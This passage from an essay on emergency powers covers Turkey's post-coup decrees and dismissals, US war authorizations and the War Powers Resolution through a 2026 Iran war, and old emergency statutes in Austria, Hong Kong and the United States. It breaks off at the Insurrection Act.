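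At the end of July 2016 Erdoğan proposed putting the intelligence agency and the General Staff under his own office. A news report, *Turkey dismisses almost 1,400 personnel from armed forces* (2016), said that this would need a constitutional amendment and therefore opposition votes. In August 2017 the government put the intelligence agency under his office by emergency decree.

Gurcan argues that the governing AKP built up the police and gendarmerie as a check on the army. The Interior Ministry tried to buy attack helicopters, armed drones and air defences for them. Erdoğan's government took over an existing armed force rather than creating a new one outside the army's command, as Mussolini had done.

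### Dismissal by list

The government dismissed people in two ways. Decree 667 let ministries and other public bodies dismiss anyone they considered linked to a terrorist organization or to a group that the National Security Council regarded as a threat. Later decrees dismissed people by name. Decree 668 listed 1,684 soldiers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Decree Law No. 668*, and Decree 669 brought the total to 3,073 within five days. These soldiers lost their ranks and passports, had fifteen days to leave official housing, and could never work for the state again.

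By choosing how to dismiss someone, the government in effect chose whether that person could go to court. It told the Venice Commission that people dismissed by a ministry could appeal to a court, but that people listed in a decree could not, because the list was a legislative act. The Commission saw no reason why some names were on the lists and others were not.

By December 2016 more than 100,000 public employees had lost their jobs. The evidence against them could include donations to a Gülen-linked bank, use of an encrypted messaging app, or a child's enrolment at a Gülen-linked school. The Venice Commission doubted that officials could have examined tens of thousands of cases properly in a few weeks. The government said it had reinstated thousands of people after they objected. It later set up a complaints commission, as the Venice Commission had suggested. The Constitutional Court then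 rejected 70,771 applications because the applicants had not gone to the complaints commission first, according to Bianet's *Constitutional Court Rejects 70,771 Applications Regarding State of Emergency*.

In the armed forces, Gurcan counts about 7,800 dismissals in four main rounds over six weeks, including 167 of 325 generals and admirals (51 percent, though he gives the figure as 45.8). The air force had nearly two pilots for each warplane before the coup attempt and only 0.8 by September 2017. The government accepted this serious loss of fighting strength, which suggests that it feared another coup more than a weaker air force.

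### Immunity for those who acted against the coup

Decree 667 freed officials from legal, administrative, financial and criminal liability for decisions they made and duties they performed under it. Decree 668 extended this protection to people who carried out measures against the coup attempt and "the ensuing actions", and backdated it to 15 July.

The government said that officials needed reassurance because they might have to depart from normal rules, such as the deadline for bringing a detainee before a judge. It said they would remain liable for personal crimes. The Venice Commission still urged it to repeal the clauses, because officials might conclude that nobody would prosecute them even for ill-treating detainees.

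Decree 696 of December 2017 gave civilians the same protection, whether or not they held any official position. The protection had no end date and covered actions taken against the coup attempt and terrorist acts of 15 July 2016, and against anything that could count as a continuation of them.

Business Recorder's *Turkish lawyers say decree grants impunity for political violence* reported the government's position that the clause protected people who had gone into the streets to defend the government. Metin Feyzioğlu, the head of the national bar union, warned that people would start shooting each other. Abdullah Gül, a former president and longtime ally of Erdoğan, also objected, according to VOA's *Critics Say Turkey's New Emergency Decree Could Incite Vigilante Groups*.

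The AKP's spokesman said the immunity applied only to 15 and 16 July 2016, but Turkish Minute (2017), an outlet run by exiles, reported conflicting statements from within the party. Adding those two dates to the decree would have settled the matter, but Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish PM* reports that Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım ruled out amendments.

Prosecutors used the immunity clauses in serious cases, according to The Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Turkish Constitutional Court upholds the impunity provisions introduced with emergency decrees* (2020). In Trabzon, they cited Decree 667 when dropping a torture complaint. In Istanbul, they declined to prosecute the killing of a military cadet by civilians during the coup attempt. If this advocacy group's account is right, the Trabzon decision contradicts the government's assurance about personal crimes. The Constitutional Court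 upheld the officials' immunity in 2019 and the civilians' immunity in 2020.

### The Constitutional Court's refusal

Article 148 of the constitution barred challenges to decree-laws issued during a state of emergency. But in 1991 the Constitutional Court had decided to treat such a decree as an ordinary decree-law, which it could review, if the decree dealt with matters that the emergency did not make necessary or applied outside the emergency's area or duration.

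In 2016 the main opposition party, the CHP, relied on this case law to argue that Decrees 668 and 669 went beyond the emergency because they reorganized institutions permanently. On 12 October the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release Concerning the Decisions on the Decree Laws* (2016) gives two reasons for abandoning the court's old test of whether a decree kept within the limits of an emergency. Applying the test required the court to examine the decree's contents, which Article 148 forbids. The test had also produced contradictory results. In 1991 the court refused to review a rule that barred lawsuits over the acts of regional governors, but in 2003 it annulled an identical rule.

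The court's reading fits the text of Article 148, which makes no exception for decrees that exceed their permitted scope. But the constitution also allowed emergency decrees only on matters that the emergency made necessary, and after the ruling the court could not enforce that limit until parliament voted on the decrees. The Venice Commission left the interpretation to the court but warned that, if the later statutes also escaped review, a government could use an emergency to rewrite the law without oversight.

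The court had also used Decree 667 itself, dismissing two of its own members on 4 August. The Venice Commission concluded that a challenge to the mass dismissal of judges would have little chance there. Yıldırım (2023), in *The Turkish Constitutional Court During the State of Emergency*, defends the court's record as an attempt to balance a grave threat against fundamental rights, but he writes from within the court. The court first examined five of the approving statutes in July 2019, a year after the emergency ended, and annulled some of their provisions.

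### How temporary measures became permanent

Most of the changes outlived the emergency because parliament had turned the decrees into ordinary statutes. Amnesty International (2021) counts more than 300 amendments to over 150 laws. The Venice Commission had argued that general rules made by emergency decree should end with the emergency, even if parliament had approved them. It wanted parliament to debate lasting reforms afterwards, under the normal procedure.

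Parliament adopted a constitutional amendment in January 2017, while several opposition deputies were in jail, and voters narrowly approved it on 16 April, with the state of emergency still in force. According to government figures cited in the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution*, the government had closed 190 media outlets since July 2016. It had also changed the election law by emergency decree before the referendum, according to the Hürriyet Daily News column *The state of emergency and the charter*.

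The amendment abolished the office of prime minister and the cabinet, and gave their executive powers to the president. It also abolished the military courts, except for disciplinary matters and some wartime offences. Most of this took effect after the elections of June 2018.

In May 2018 parliament passed Law 7142, an enabling act that let the outgoing cabinet adapt existing statutes to the new constitution by decree-law. The cabinet used this power to issue Decree 703, which repealed the statutes on the General Staff and the Supreme Military Council. Erdoğan then replaced those statutes with presidential decrees. The first, issued on 10 July, placed the General Staff and each service command under the defence minister and kept the president's right to give commanders direct orders. Another made him chairman of the Supreme Military Council. According to NoonPost, the same chain of command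 is still in force in 2026.

Parliament had made the 2016 changes permanent by putting them into statutes, but the president could now rewrite the rules on military command himself by decree. Parliament can override such a decree by passing a law on the same subject, but from 2018 the president's party and its ally held a majority there.

The emergency ended on 18 July 2018, and a week later parliament adopted Law 7145. According to Human Rights Watch's *Turkey* (2018), the law let authorities under the president dismiss judges and other public officials for three years. It also allowed prolonged detention and restrictions on movement and assembly. Turkey's Human Rights Association, İHD, called it a permanent state of emergency. That description fit the hundreds of amendments already in ordinary law better than it fit the dismissal power, which had an end date.

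### What the coup attempt justified

The coup attempt justified declaring an emergency, as the Venice Commission accepted without reservation. It also gave the government good reason to remove suspected plotters quickly, without waiting for their trials to end. Decree 669 dismissed officers including Levent Türkkan, the closest aide to the chief of the General Staff. He testified that he had been in touch with Gülen's movement since he was a 14-year-old cadet, and that it had given him the questions for his entrance exam.

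But it could have suspended them, which would have removed them from command just as quickly and left room to correct mistakes. Turkey had recently made such mistakes. From 2008 the courts had tried many senior officers for plotting coups, in cases that the government later said relied on evidence fabricated by Gülenists. Gurcan argues that those trials cleared the way for Gülenist officers, with the AKP's tacit and sometimes open support.

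The case for changing the chain of command is fairly strong. Many democracies put their armed forces under a defence ministry, and a direct line to the force commanders would help a president whose chief of staff had been captured or was plotting against him. But Gurcan distinguishes civilian control from democratic control, which also requires effective oversight by parliament and others. The reforms moved power from generals to the president and ministers without giving parliament a stronger role. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) likewise found that civilian rule of the army had not made Turkey's civil-military relations democratic.

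The danger of a second coup is a weaker argument for the repeated extensions. In December 2016, after the mass dismissals and tens of thousands of arrests, the Venice Commission already called that danger highly speculative. Some measures had no obvious connection with the coup attempt. Decree 668, which moved the gendarmerie, also set rules for hiring teachers on contract. The open-ended immunity for civilians is hardest to defend, since the government granted it seventeen months after the coup attempt.

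The government could have passed the same changes to the forces as ordinary bills in the summer of 2016. Parliament had met at once in July to approve the emergency, and the AKP had a majority of its own, so urgency does not explain the use of decrees either. Decrees spared the government a debate before the changes took effect, and prevented the Constitutional Court from reviewing them until parliament voted.

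## United States: war authorizations without an end, from 1964 to 2026

The United States Congress has passed war authorizations so broad that later presidents could open new campaigns in new countries without another vote. Unlike the German act of 1933, these authorizations leave Congress its lawmaking power and its control of the budget. They also don't change who commands the army, since the constitution already makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress gives up only its vote before a war, but that check can be hard to recover because the president can veto a repeal.

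### The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. The ship was eavesdropping on North Vietnam's coastal defences, while South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast under a secret Pentagon programme. On 4 August the Maddox reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes, told the country that North Vietnam had attacked twice without provocation, and asked Congress for a resolution of support.

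The second attack never happened. The Maddox soon cabled that bad weather and "overeager sonarmen" might explain many of the reports, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not pass these doubts on to Johnson, according to the National Archives' *Tonkin Gulf Resolution (1964)*. Decades later Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructed the night in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* from 122 intelligence reports based on intercepted signals. The NSA's official version had used only fifteen. He found that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats from the first fight. NSA staff had kept nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of their reports, and the administration's main proof was a translation that combined two unrelated messages. Hanyok thinks the staff left out whatever contradicted the Navy's claim because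 they wanted to support it, but he does not think anyone forged evidence.

His study appeared in a classified journal in 2001, and the agency released it in 2005, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply from within the NSA, called his argument against a second attack even more convincing than earlier arguments.

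Congress had voted on 7 August 1964, three days after the reported attack. The House passed the resolution by 416 to 0 after 40 minutes of debate, and the Senate passed it by 88 to 2 after nine hours (Kenworthy, *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves; Khanh Sets State of Siege*, New York Times).

The resolution's first section supported the president's determination to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and "to prevent further aggression". The second said that the United States was ready, "as the President determines", to use armed force to help any state under the Southeast Asian defence treaty that asked for it. Neither section limited the number of troops or the length of the fighting. The third said that the resolution would expire when the president decided that the region was secure. Congress could end it earlier by concurrent resolution, which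 both chambers pass and the president cannot veto, so members had reason to think that simple majorities could take the power back.

They also had reassuring precedents. Congress had passed similar resolutions for President Eisenhower over Formosa (Taiwan) in 1955 and the Middle East in 1957, and he had not gone to war under either. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee in 1964, had worried during the Eisenhower years that Congress was giving away its war powers, according to a history by the U.S. Senate. He voted for the Formosa resolution anyway and managed the Tonkin debate for Johnson. Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted no, predicted that later generations would regret "such a historic mistake", as the National Archives' *Senate Roll Call Tally Sheet for Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (1964) records. Some who voted yes later said they had not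 known they were voting for war. They had a better excuse than the French members of 1940, because Laval had told those members what he intended.

### Repeal while the war went on

Johnson used the resolution as his legal basis for a war that at its height involved more than half a million American troops. On 24 June 1970, the Senate voted 81 to 10 to repeal it through an amendment by Republican Robert Dole. President Richard Nixon signed the repeal on 12 January 1971, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Congress Repeals the Tonkin Gulf Resolution*.

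Nixon lost little by signing the repeal. NZPA-Reuter's *Tonkin Resolution Repealed*, a June 1970 news agency report, called the Senate's vote mainly symbolic because his administration said it did not rely on the resolution. The Justice Department's *Effect of a Repeal of the Tonkin Gulf Resolution*, however, had warned that repeal could call the legal basis of some actions into question and show foreign powers a lack of national support. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in its account of the resolution that American combat troops stayed for another two years and Congress kept funding them.

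Courts treated Congress's funding of the war as a form of consent. In 1971 a drafted soldier with orders for Vietnam argued that the repeal of the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution had removed one of two essential grounds for the war's legality. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected his argument because it had already held that Congress could approve a war by other means, such as funding it and extending the draft. In 1973, however, the federal appeals court in Washington said that a repealed resolution could not justify continuing the war indefinitely, according to The Harvard Crimson, but it did not order the war to stop.

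Congress eventually ended US military action in Indochina by cutting off funds, after repealing the war's authorization had failed to end it. In June 1973 Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have cut off funds for bombing Cambodia, and the House failed to override him. He then accepted a cut-off for all of Indochina from 15 August, because the government needed the rest of the money.

### The War Powers Resolution and the Chadha ruling

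In November 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. The House voted 284 to 135, four votes more than it needed, and the Senate 75 to 18. The law requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. It provides two ways to end a war that Congress has not authorized. Under section 5(b), the president must end the use of force after 60 days unless Congress votes to approve it, though he can take up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. Section 5(c) requires him to withdraw whenever both chambers direct him to by concurrent resolution.

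Ten years later the Supreme Court undercut section 5(c) in a case about deportation. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a former student, stay in the country, and the House alone had overruled them, as a statute allowed. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. The concurrent resolution that section 5(c) relies on passes both chambers but never goes to the president.

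Most lawyers therefore consider section 5(c) unconstitutional, although no court has decided the question (Anderson, 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*). The ruling also cast doubt on similar termination clauses in other laws, including the National Emergencies Act, and in any future authorization with a clause like section 3 of the Tonkin resolution.

Congress responded in 1983 by giving the Senate a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but which the president can veto. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) calls the result an inversion of the constitutional scheme. A president was supposed to need a majority in Congress to start a war, but Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop one if the president vetoes its resolution.

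The 60-day limit survived Chadha because it needs no further vote. It works like the British emergency regulations that lapse unless Parliament approves them. In 1980 the Justice Department accepted that Congress could impose such a limit. Presidents have instead disputed when it applies, which is easier because the law doesn't define "hostilities". A House committee wrote in a report at the time that the word covered even a confrontation without shooting. In 1975 the State Department told Congress it meant active exchanges of fire between units.

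Just Security describes two ways around the 60-day limit. One is to treat a single conflict as a series of separate incidents, each with its own 60 days. Ronald Reagan's administration did this while fighting Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and Joe Biden's did it while fighting militias in Iraq and Syria. The other is to deny that the fighting counts as hostilities. Barack Obama's administration made this argument in 2011 about air strikes in Libya, against the view of the Justice Department's legal office. In November 2025 a senior official in Donald Trump's administration made it about strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. The official argued that the law concerned danger to American personnel, and that the strikes came mostly from unmanned aircraft, too far away for anyone on the boats to hit back. If that is right, a president could use unmanned forces for years without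 the 60-day limit applying.

### The authorization of September 2001

Congress passed its broadest current authorization on 14 September 2001, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. The House voted 420 to 1 and the Senate 98 to 0. The authorization lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those nations, organizations or persons "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The force must be used to prevent further terrorism against the United States by the same nations, organizations or persons.

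The sentence names no enemy or country and has no end date. The words "he determines" let the president decide who was responsible. Congress had insisted on the only firm limit, the link to the attacks of 11 September. The White House's first draft would have allowed force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the administration asked to add the words "in the United States", and that he refused. The addition would arguably have extended an unlimited war power to American soil.

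Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against. She warned of an open-ended war with no exit strategy or focused target, though she did not dispute that the country could defend itself.

Presidents have since stretched the link to the 2001 attacks. Government lawyers borrowed from the law of war the idea that a group that joins one side of a conflict becomes an enemy of the other. They called such groups "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the authorization. In 2012 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, Jeh Johnson, defined an associated force as an organized armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and is fighting the United States or its partners. By then Congress had used the phrase in a law on detention, which made it harder to argue that the executive had invented this reading. The government has relied on it to fight al-Shabaab, a group in Somalia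 that did not exist in 2001.

The Islamic State, or ISIS, was harder to fit under the 2001 authorization. Al-Qaeda had disowned the group by the time American bombing began in 2014, and the two were fighting each other in Syria. The Obama administration first reported its strikes to Congress as separate incidents, then said that the authorization covered them. It reasoned that ISIS had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which American forces had fought since 2004, and that their split did not end that fight. This reasoning isn't absurd, since otherwise a group could escape the authorization by changing its name. But it extended a law about those responsible for the September 11 attacks to a group that was at war with al-Qaeda.

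In 2015 Obama also asked Congress for a separate three-year authorization against ISIS. Congress never voted on it, and the bombing continued without it. A broad old authorization can suit members of Congress because it lets military action continue without a vote that might later embarrass them.

An official report in December 2016 listed six countries where the United States was using force under this authority: Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. A 2018 report added Niger. By early 2018, Congress's researchers had found the authorization cited for 19 countries, but they also counted detentions and deployments. Just Security reports that the government still relied on the authorization for a few operations in 2026, and counts Nigeria, Somalia, Syria and Iraq among the countries Trump bombed in the six months to May.

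### The end of the Iraq authorizations

Congress authorized war against Iraq in 1991, to drive its army out of Kuwait, and again in October 2002. The second authorization let the president defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein's government in 2003, but both laws stayed in force. In January 2020 the first Trump administration cited the 2002 law to justify killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, because the strike took place in Baghdad.

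The Senate voted 66 to 30 in March 2023 to repeal both laws, but the House did not take up the bill. The annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 repealed them. Much like Nixon in 1971, he gave up authority he was not using. Presidents seem willing to sign away an authorization once they no longer need it, so these repeals are little evidence of whether Congress could take back one that a president wanted to keep. The 2001 authorization remains in force.

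### Venezuela and Iran

Repeal also did little to restrain Trump, who claimed in 2026 that he needed no authorization. According to Anderson, a former government lawyer, the executive branch bases this claim on the theory that the president may use force on his own for important national interests, as long as the fighting isn't extensive enough to count as a "war". The argument relies heavily on history. Presidents have often used force without permission and Congress has seldom objected, so decades of broad authorizations and silence became evidence that presidents could act on their own.

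In January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further military action there. Within a week two Republicans had changed sides, and Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to block it. A similar measure failed in the House on a 215 to 215 tie.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A resolution to end the war failed in the House in early March, 212 to 219, according to the American Subcontractors Association, a trade group that follows Congress. The 60-day limit expired on 1 May. Trump wrote to Congress that day that a ceasefire on 7 April had "terminated" the hostilities, but he also said the same day that the country was in a war. American ships were blockading Iran's ports at the time, and on 19 April a destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian vessel.

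By June enough members had changed their minds for a resolution to pass. Anderson attributes this to the war's unpopularity, the missed deadline, and the defeat of several sitting Republicans by challengers whom Trump supported. On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed against an imminent attack. The Senate approved it by 50 to 48 on 23 June. Two Republicans were absent, and Democrats used their absence to go straight to a final vote, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026).

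This was the first concurrent resolution both chambers had passed under section 5(c), fifty-three years after Congress wrote that section. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless" (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The White House said the measure had no legal force and that there were no hostilities left to end. Trump resumed the bombing in July (Finucane and Bridgeman 2026, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*).

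Whether he broke the law depends on how broadly Chadha applies. Demand Progress, a campaign group, argues that resolutions under section 5(c) differ from ordinary concurrent resolutions because Congress wrote the section to bind the president. But Congress's intent doesn't show that it had the power to do so. A better argument is that the constitution gives Congress the decision to go to war, so if a president is fighting without authorization, a resolution telling him to stop takes away no right that he had. In Chadha, by contrast, officials had been using a power that a statute gave them. The Supreme Court could accept this distinction, but its opinion in Chadha was broad enough that it might well not.

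Anderson thinks the vote matters even if section 5(c) is void, because it weakens the claim that Congress has silently consented. It may also make judges more willing to hear a case, since some courts have said they would step in only if the two branches had reached a "constitutional impasse". The lobbying group NIAC Action tested this in September by suing to have the war declared unconstitutional (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*). Courts have repeatedly avoided ruling on the War Powers Resolution.

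After the bombing resumed, the House passed another resolution on 23 July by 214 to 208, but the Senate rejected a joint resolution by 47 to 49, according to CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026). A further attempt failed in the Senate on 24 September by 49 to 50, one vote short of a tie that Vance could have broken. Four Republicans supported it and one Democrat, John Fetterman, opposed it, according to *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026).

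### The votes needed to take a grant back

The House has 435 members and the Senate 100. If all of them vote, Congress can grant a power with 218 representatives, 51 senators (or 50 and the vice president) and the president's signature. Repealing the grant over a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president can therefore keep the power with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. The veto would stand even if every representative and 66 senators, 501 of the 535 members of Congress, voted to override it.

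| Measure | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonkin resolution, 1964 | 416–0 | 88–2 | Became law |
| Authorization after the 2001 attacks | 420–1 | 98–0 | Became law |
| Iraq authorization, 2002 | 296–133 | 77–23 | Became law |
| Ending support for the war in Yemen, 2019 | 247–175 | 54–46 | Vetoed |
| Barring hostilities with Iran, 2020 | 227–186 | 55–45 | Vetoed |
| Ending the war with Iran, June 2026 | 215–208 | 50–48 | No veto possible; president did not comply |

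The three grants all passed with more than two-thirds of the vote in each chamber, and none of the three attempts to stop a war came close to that share. Timing is part of the reason. Members voted for the first two grants within days of an attack, or what they believed was one, when few wanted to oppose the president. By the time they wanted to withdraw support, the war had become a partisan issue.

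Congress will be much less friendly to Trump from January 2027. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, with four races still open, and 56 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). That leaves them 28 to 32 votes short of the 290 needed for a two-thirds majority in the House, and 11 short of the 67 needed in the Senate. If Fetterman votes as he did in September, they will need 12 of the 44 Republican senators, three times as many as supported the last resolution.

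Democrats can still use their majority to force Trump to veto a joint resolution ending the Iran war. From January they will decide what the House votes on, and a fast procedure created in 1983 lets the Senate pass such a resolution by a simple majority. That procedure applies only to fighting that Congress has not authorized, so it doesn't cover repeal of the 2001 authorization. A repeal bill would normally need the support of 60 senators to reach a vote, four more than the Democrats have.

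*Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson 2026) concludes that opponents of the war will have to wait for bills that Trump needs, and will probably require some Republican votes even then. In Trump's first term, after he vetoed the Yemen resolution, the coalition behind it used this approach, adding some limits on American support to defence bills that he signed to get the money.

Control of spending also lets Congress restrain a president by doing nothing. He can veto a law that ends a war, but he can't make Congress pass one that pays for it. A majority in either chamber can refuse extra funds, as can 41 senators. Refusing funds takes time to have an effect, because the armed forces can fight for a while on money they already have. Members also dislike voting against supplies for troops in the field, as the later years of the Vietnam War showed.

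### Speed and shifting enemies

Supporters of broad authorizations point out that Congress moves more slowly than attackers do. Terrorist groups split, merge, rename themselves and cross borders, so a law that listed them would soon be out of date. An enemy could also use a list of permitted countries to work out where to hide, and an end date might encourage it to wait. In July 2026 the Republican senator John Kennedy made a related argument about Iran, saying that forcing a president to withdraw in the middle of a war would be a huge blow to American credibility.

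The argument from speed is weak. Congress passed the 1964 and 2001 measures each within three days of the events that prompted them. The War Powers Resolution lets the president respond to a sudden attack on American territory or forces, and gives him 60 days before he needs a vote. If anything, Congress moved too fast in 1964, when a few weeks of inquiry might have uncovered the captain's doubts.

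Enemies change, as the rise of ISIS showed. That justifies letting the president add a group that meets a stated test, but it doesn't explain why the permission should last forever. In 2018 Senators Bob Corker and Tim Kaine proposed a replacement for the 2001 authorization that would have let presidents add groups and report each one to Congress. Congress could then have removed a group by passing a law, but the president could have vetoed it, so Congress would still have needed two-thirds of both chambers to remove a group the president wanted to keep.

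A sunset clause would shift the burden of winning a vote from Congress to the president without conflicting with Chadha. If the 2001 authorization expired every three years, the president would need a majority in both chambers to renew it, so either chamber could end it by voting no. Hungary's repeated renewals show that a loyal majority can make such votes routine, though in the United States the president's opponents often control at least one chamber. A sunset clause would not have affected the Iran war, because Trump began it without an authorization that could expire.

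## Old emergency statutes brought back into use: Austria, Hong Kong and the United States

The members of Congress who passed the 2001 authorization knew that they were permitting a war, even if they did not foresee how far it would spread. Governments have also relied on much older laws that a past legislature passed for one crisis and never repealed. A government can declare that the old wording covers a new situation without having to win a vote. The sitting legislature then has no say unless it repeals the law or cancels what the government has done under it.

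### Austria: a wartime economic law, 1917 to 1934

Austria's imperial parliament passed the War Economy Enabling Act on 24 July 1917. It let the government issue decree-laws without consulting parliament to relieve economic hardship. The empire collapsed the next year, but the new republic kept the act and in 1920 confirmed it in a transitional constitutional law, according to the House of Austrian History's page *1917*.

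Engelbert Dollfuss, a Christian Social politician, became chancellor in 1932 with a majority of one in the National Council, the elected chamber. That October his government used the act to make the directors of a failed bank liable for its losses, which was at least an economic matter.

On 4 March 1933 Austria's National Council was debating a rail strike when a dispute broke out over a vote decided by a single ballot. The chamber's president, the Social Democrat Karl Renner, resigned so that he could vote with his party. The second and third presidents, who came from other parties, then resigned too. Nobody was left to close the sitting, and the rules did not cover the loss of all three.

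The members could have solved this by meeting and electing new presidents. The third president, Sepp Straffner, called them back for 15 March, but Dollfuss sent police to the building. Some opposition members had arrived early and held a sitting of a few minutes, while the police kept others out. The Austrian Constitutional Court's *Activity Report 2023* treats this as the first act of a three-act coup. The government called it the "self-elimination" of parliament.

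Since 1929 Austria's federal president had been able to issue emergency decrees, but only with the agreement of a committee of the National Council. Dollfuss used the act of 1917 instead because it did not require the committee's agreement. The act was the basis for all his emergency decrees until the constitution of 1934, according to the Austria-Forum encyclopedia entry *Kriegswirtschaftliches Ermächtigungsgesetz*. In March 1933 the government used it to censor newspapers, on the ground that public disorder would damage the economy. At the end of that month the government dissolved the Social Democrats' paramilitary force, and in the summer it set up an auxiliary corps recruited from friendly militias.

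The Constitutional Court could have annulled the decrees, and the Social Democratic government of Vienna had asked it to. In May 1933 several judges close to the government resigned. A decree under the 1917 act then barred the other judges whom parliament had nominated from sitting while any of those seats remained vacant. Parliament could not meet to fill the seats, so the court could no longer function.

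In February 1934 the army and allied militias crushed an uprising by Social Democrats, and the government banned their party and cancelled its 72 seats. It then issued a new constitution by decree and recalled what was left of the National Council on 30 April to approve it. Of the 165 members elected in 1930, 76 attended, and all but two voted in favour. A constitutional law needed half the members to be present, which meant 83 in the full chamber but 47 without the Social Democrats, so the 76 were a quorum only because the seats had been cancelled. The old constitution also required a referendum on a total revision, and the government held none.

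The same vote gave the government parliament's remaining powers. Dollfuss had ruled without parliament for more than a year by then, so he probably wanted a stronger legal basis for the new constitution than a wartime economic law. Austria repealed the 1917 act only in July 1946.

### Hong Kong: the ordinance of 1922

Hong Kong's colonial legislature passed the Emergency Regulations Ordinance in a single day in February 1922, during a seamen's strike that had crippled the port. Unlike the Austrian act, which named economic hardship as its subject, the ordinance is not limited to any subject. It lets the head of government, sitting with an advisory council, make "any regulations whatsoever which he may consider desirable in the public interest", as quoted in dcc.law's *High Court Gives Landmark Judgment in Emergency Regulations and Anti-Mask Law Case*. He need only consider the occasion to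 be one of emergency or public danger. The ordinance remained in force after Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997.

On 4 October 2019, after four months of mass protests, the Chief Executive, Carrie Lam, used the ordinance to ban face coverings at public gatherings, including lawful ones. The Legislative Council had not voted on the ban. Twenty-four of its members took the government to court, and so did a former member, Leung Kwok-hung.

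The Court of First Instance ruled for the challengers on 18 November 2019. Under the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, the Legislative Council makes the laws. The two judges held that the ordinance gave the executive a general lawmaking power that the Basic Law did not allow, at least when the government relied on "public danger". They left open whether the ordinance would be valid in a true emergency. They also found several of the mask restrictions disproportionate.

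The Court of Appeal reversed most of this in April 2020. It held that the ordinance did not confer unlimited power, and it struck down the mask ban only for lawful gatherings. On 21 December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal upheld the ordinance and the entire ban. According to Human Rights Pulse's *Hong Kong’s Highest Court Upholds Ban on Face-Coverings*, the court relied on three controls: the Legislative Council could amend or repeal any regulation, courts could strike down regulations that violated fundamental rights, and courts could review whether an emergency existed, since that is an objective question.

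The Hong Kong Government welcomed the court's acceptance that emergencies require "wide and flexible" powers. A case note, *Judicial control and interpretation of emergency powers* (2021), argues that none of the court's controls meaningfully constrains the executive.

The Legislative Council was certainly a weak check on emergency regulations by then. Regulations made under the ordinance stay in force if the council does nothing. In July 2020 Lam had used the same ordinance to postpone the council's election by a year, citing the pandemic. That November the government disqualified four opposition members under a decision from Beijing, and nearly all the other opposition members resigned in protest. When the court ruled a month later that the council could repeal emergency regulations, almost none of the remaining members were likely to try.

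### The National Emergencies Act

In the 1970s, the United States Congress tried to deal with its old emergency laws and found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended their legal effect and set rules for new ones. A president must declare an emergency publicly and name the laws he is using, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.

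The rules have not kept emergencies short, because the president alone decides on renewal. In October 2026 there were 51 active emergencies, and the longest, over Iran, had lasted 47 years. These figures come from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, as quoted in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (Somin 2026). A declaration lets the president use powers in more than 130 statutory provisions, including those to take over communications networks, freeze bank accounts and control domestic transport.

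The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's consent, but since the Chadha ruling Congress can do so only by a resolution that the president can veto. Congress tried to end one in 2019, when Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that it had declined to fund and took some of the money from military construction. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. The act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, a duty that Congress ignored for decades.

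Courts can still limit these powers by ruling on what a particular law allows, so Healy (2024) went too far in telling a Senate committee that the only remaining check was the president's self-restraint. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs, though it left the president's power to impose sanctions intact.

### The Insurrection Act

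The main laws on using force inside the United States don't depend on a declared national emergency, so ending an emergency would not affect them. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law. POGO's *The Sweeping Presidential Powers Allowed by National Emergencies* names the Insurrection Act as one of the chief exceptions.

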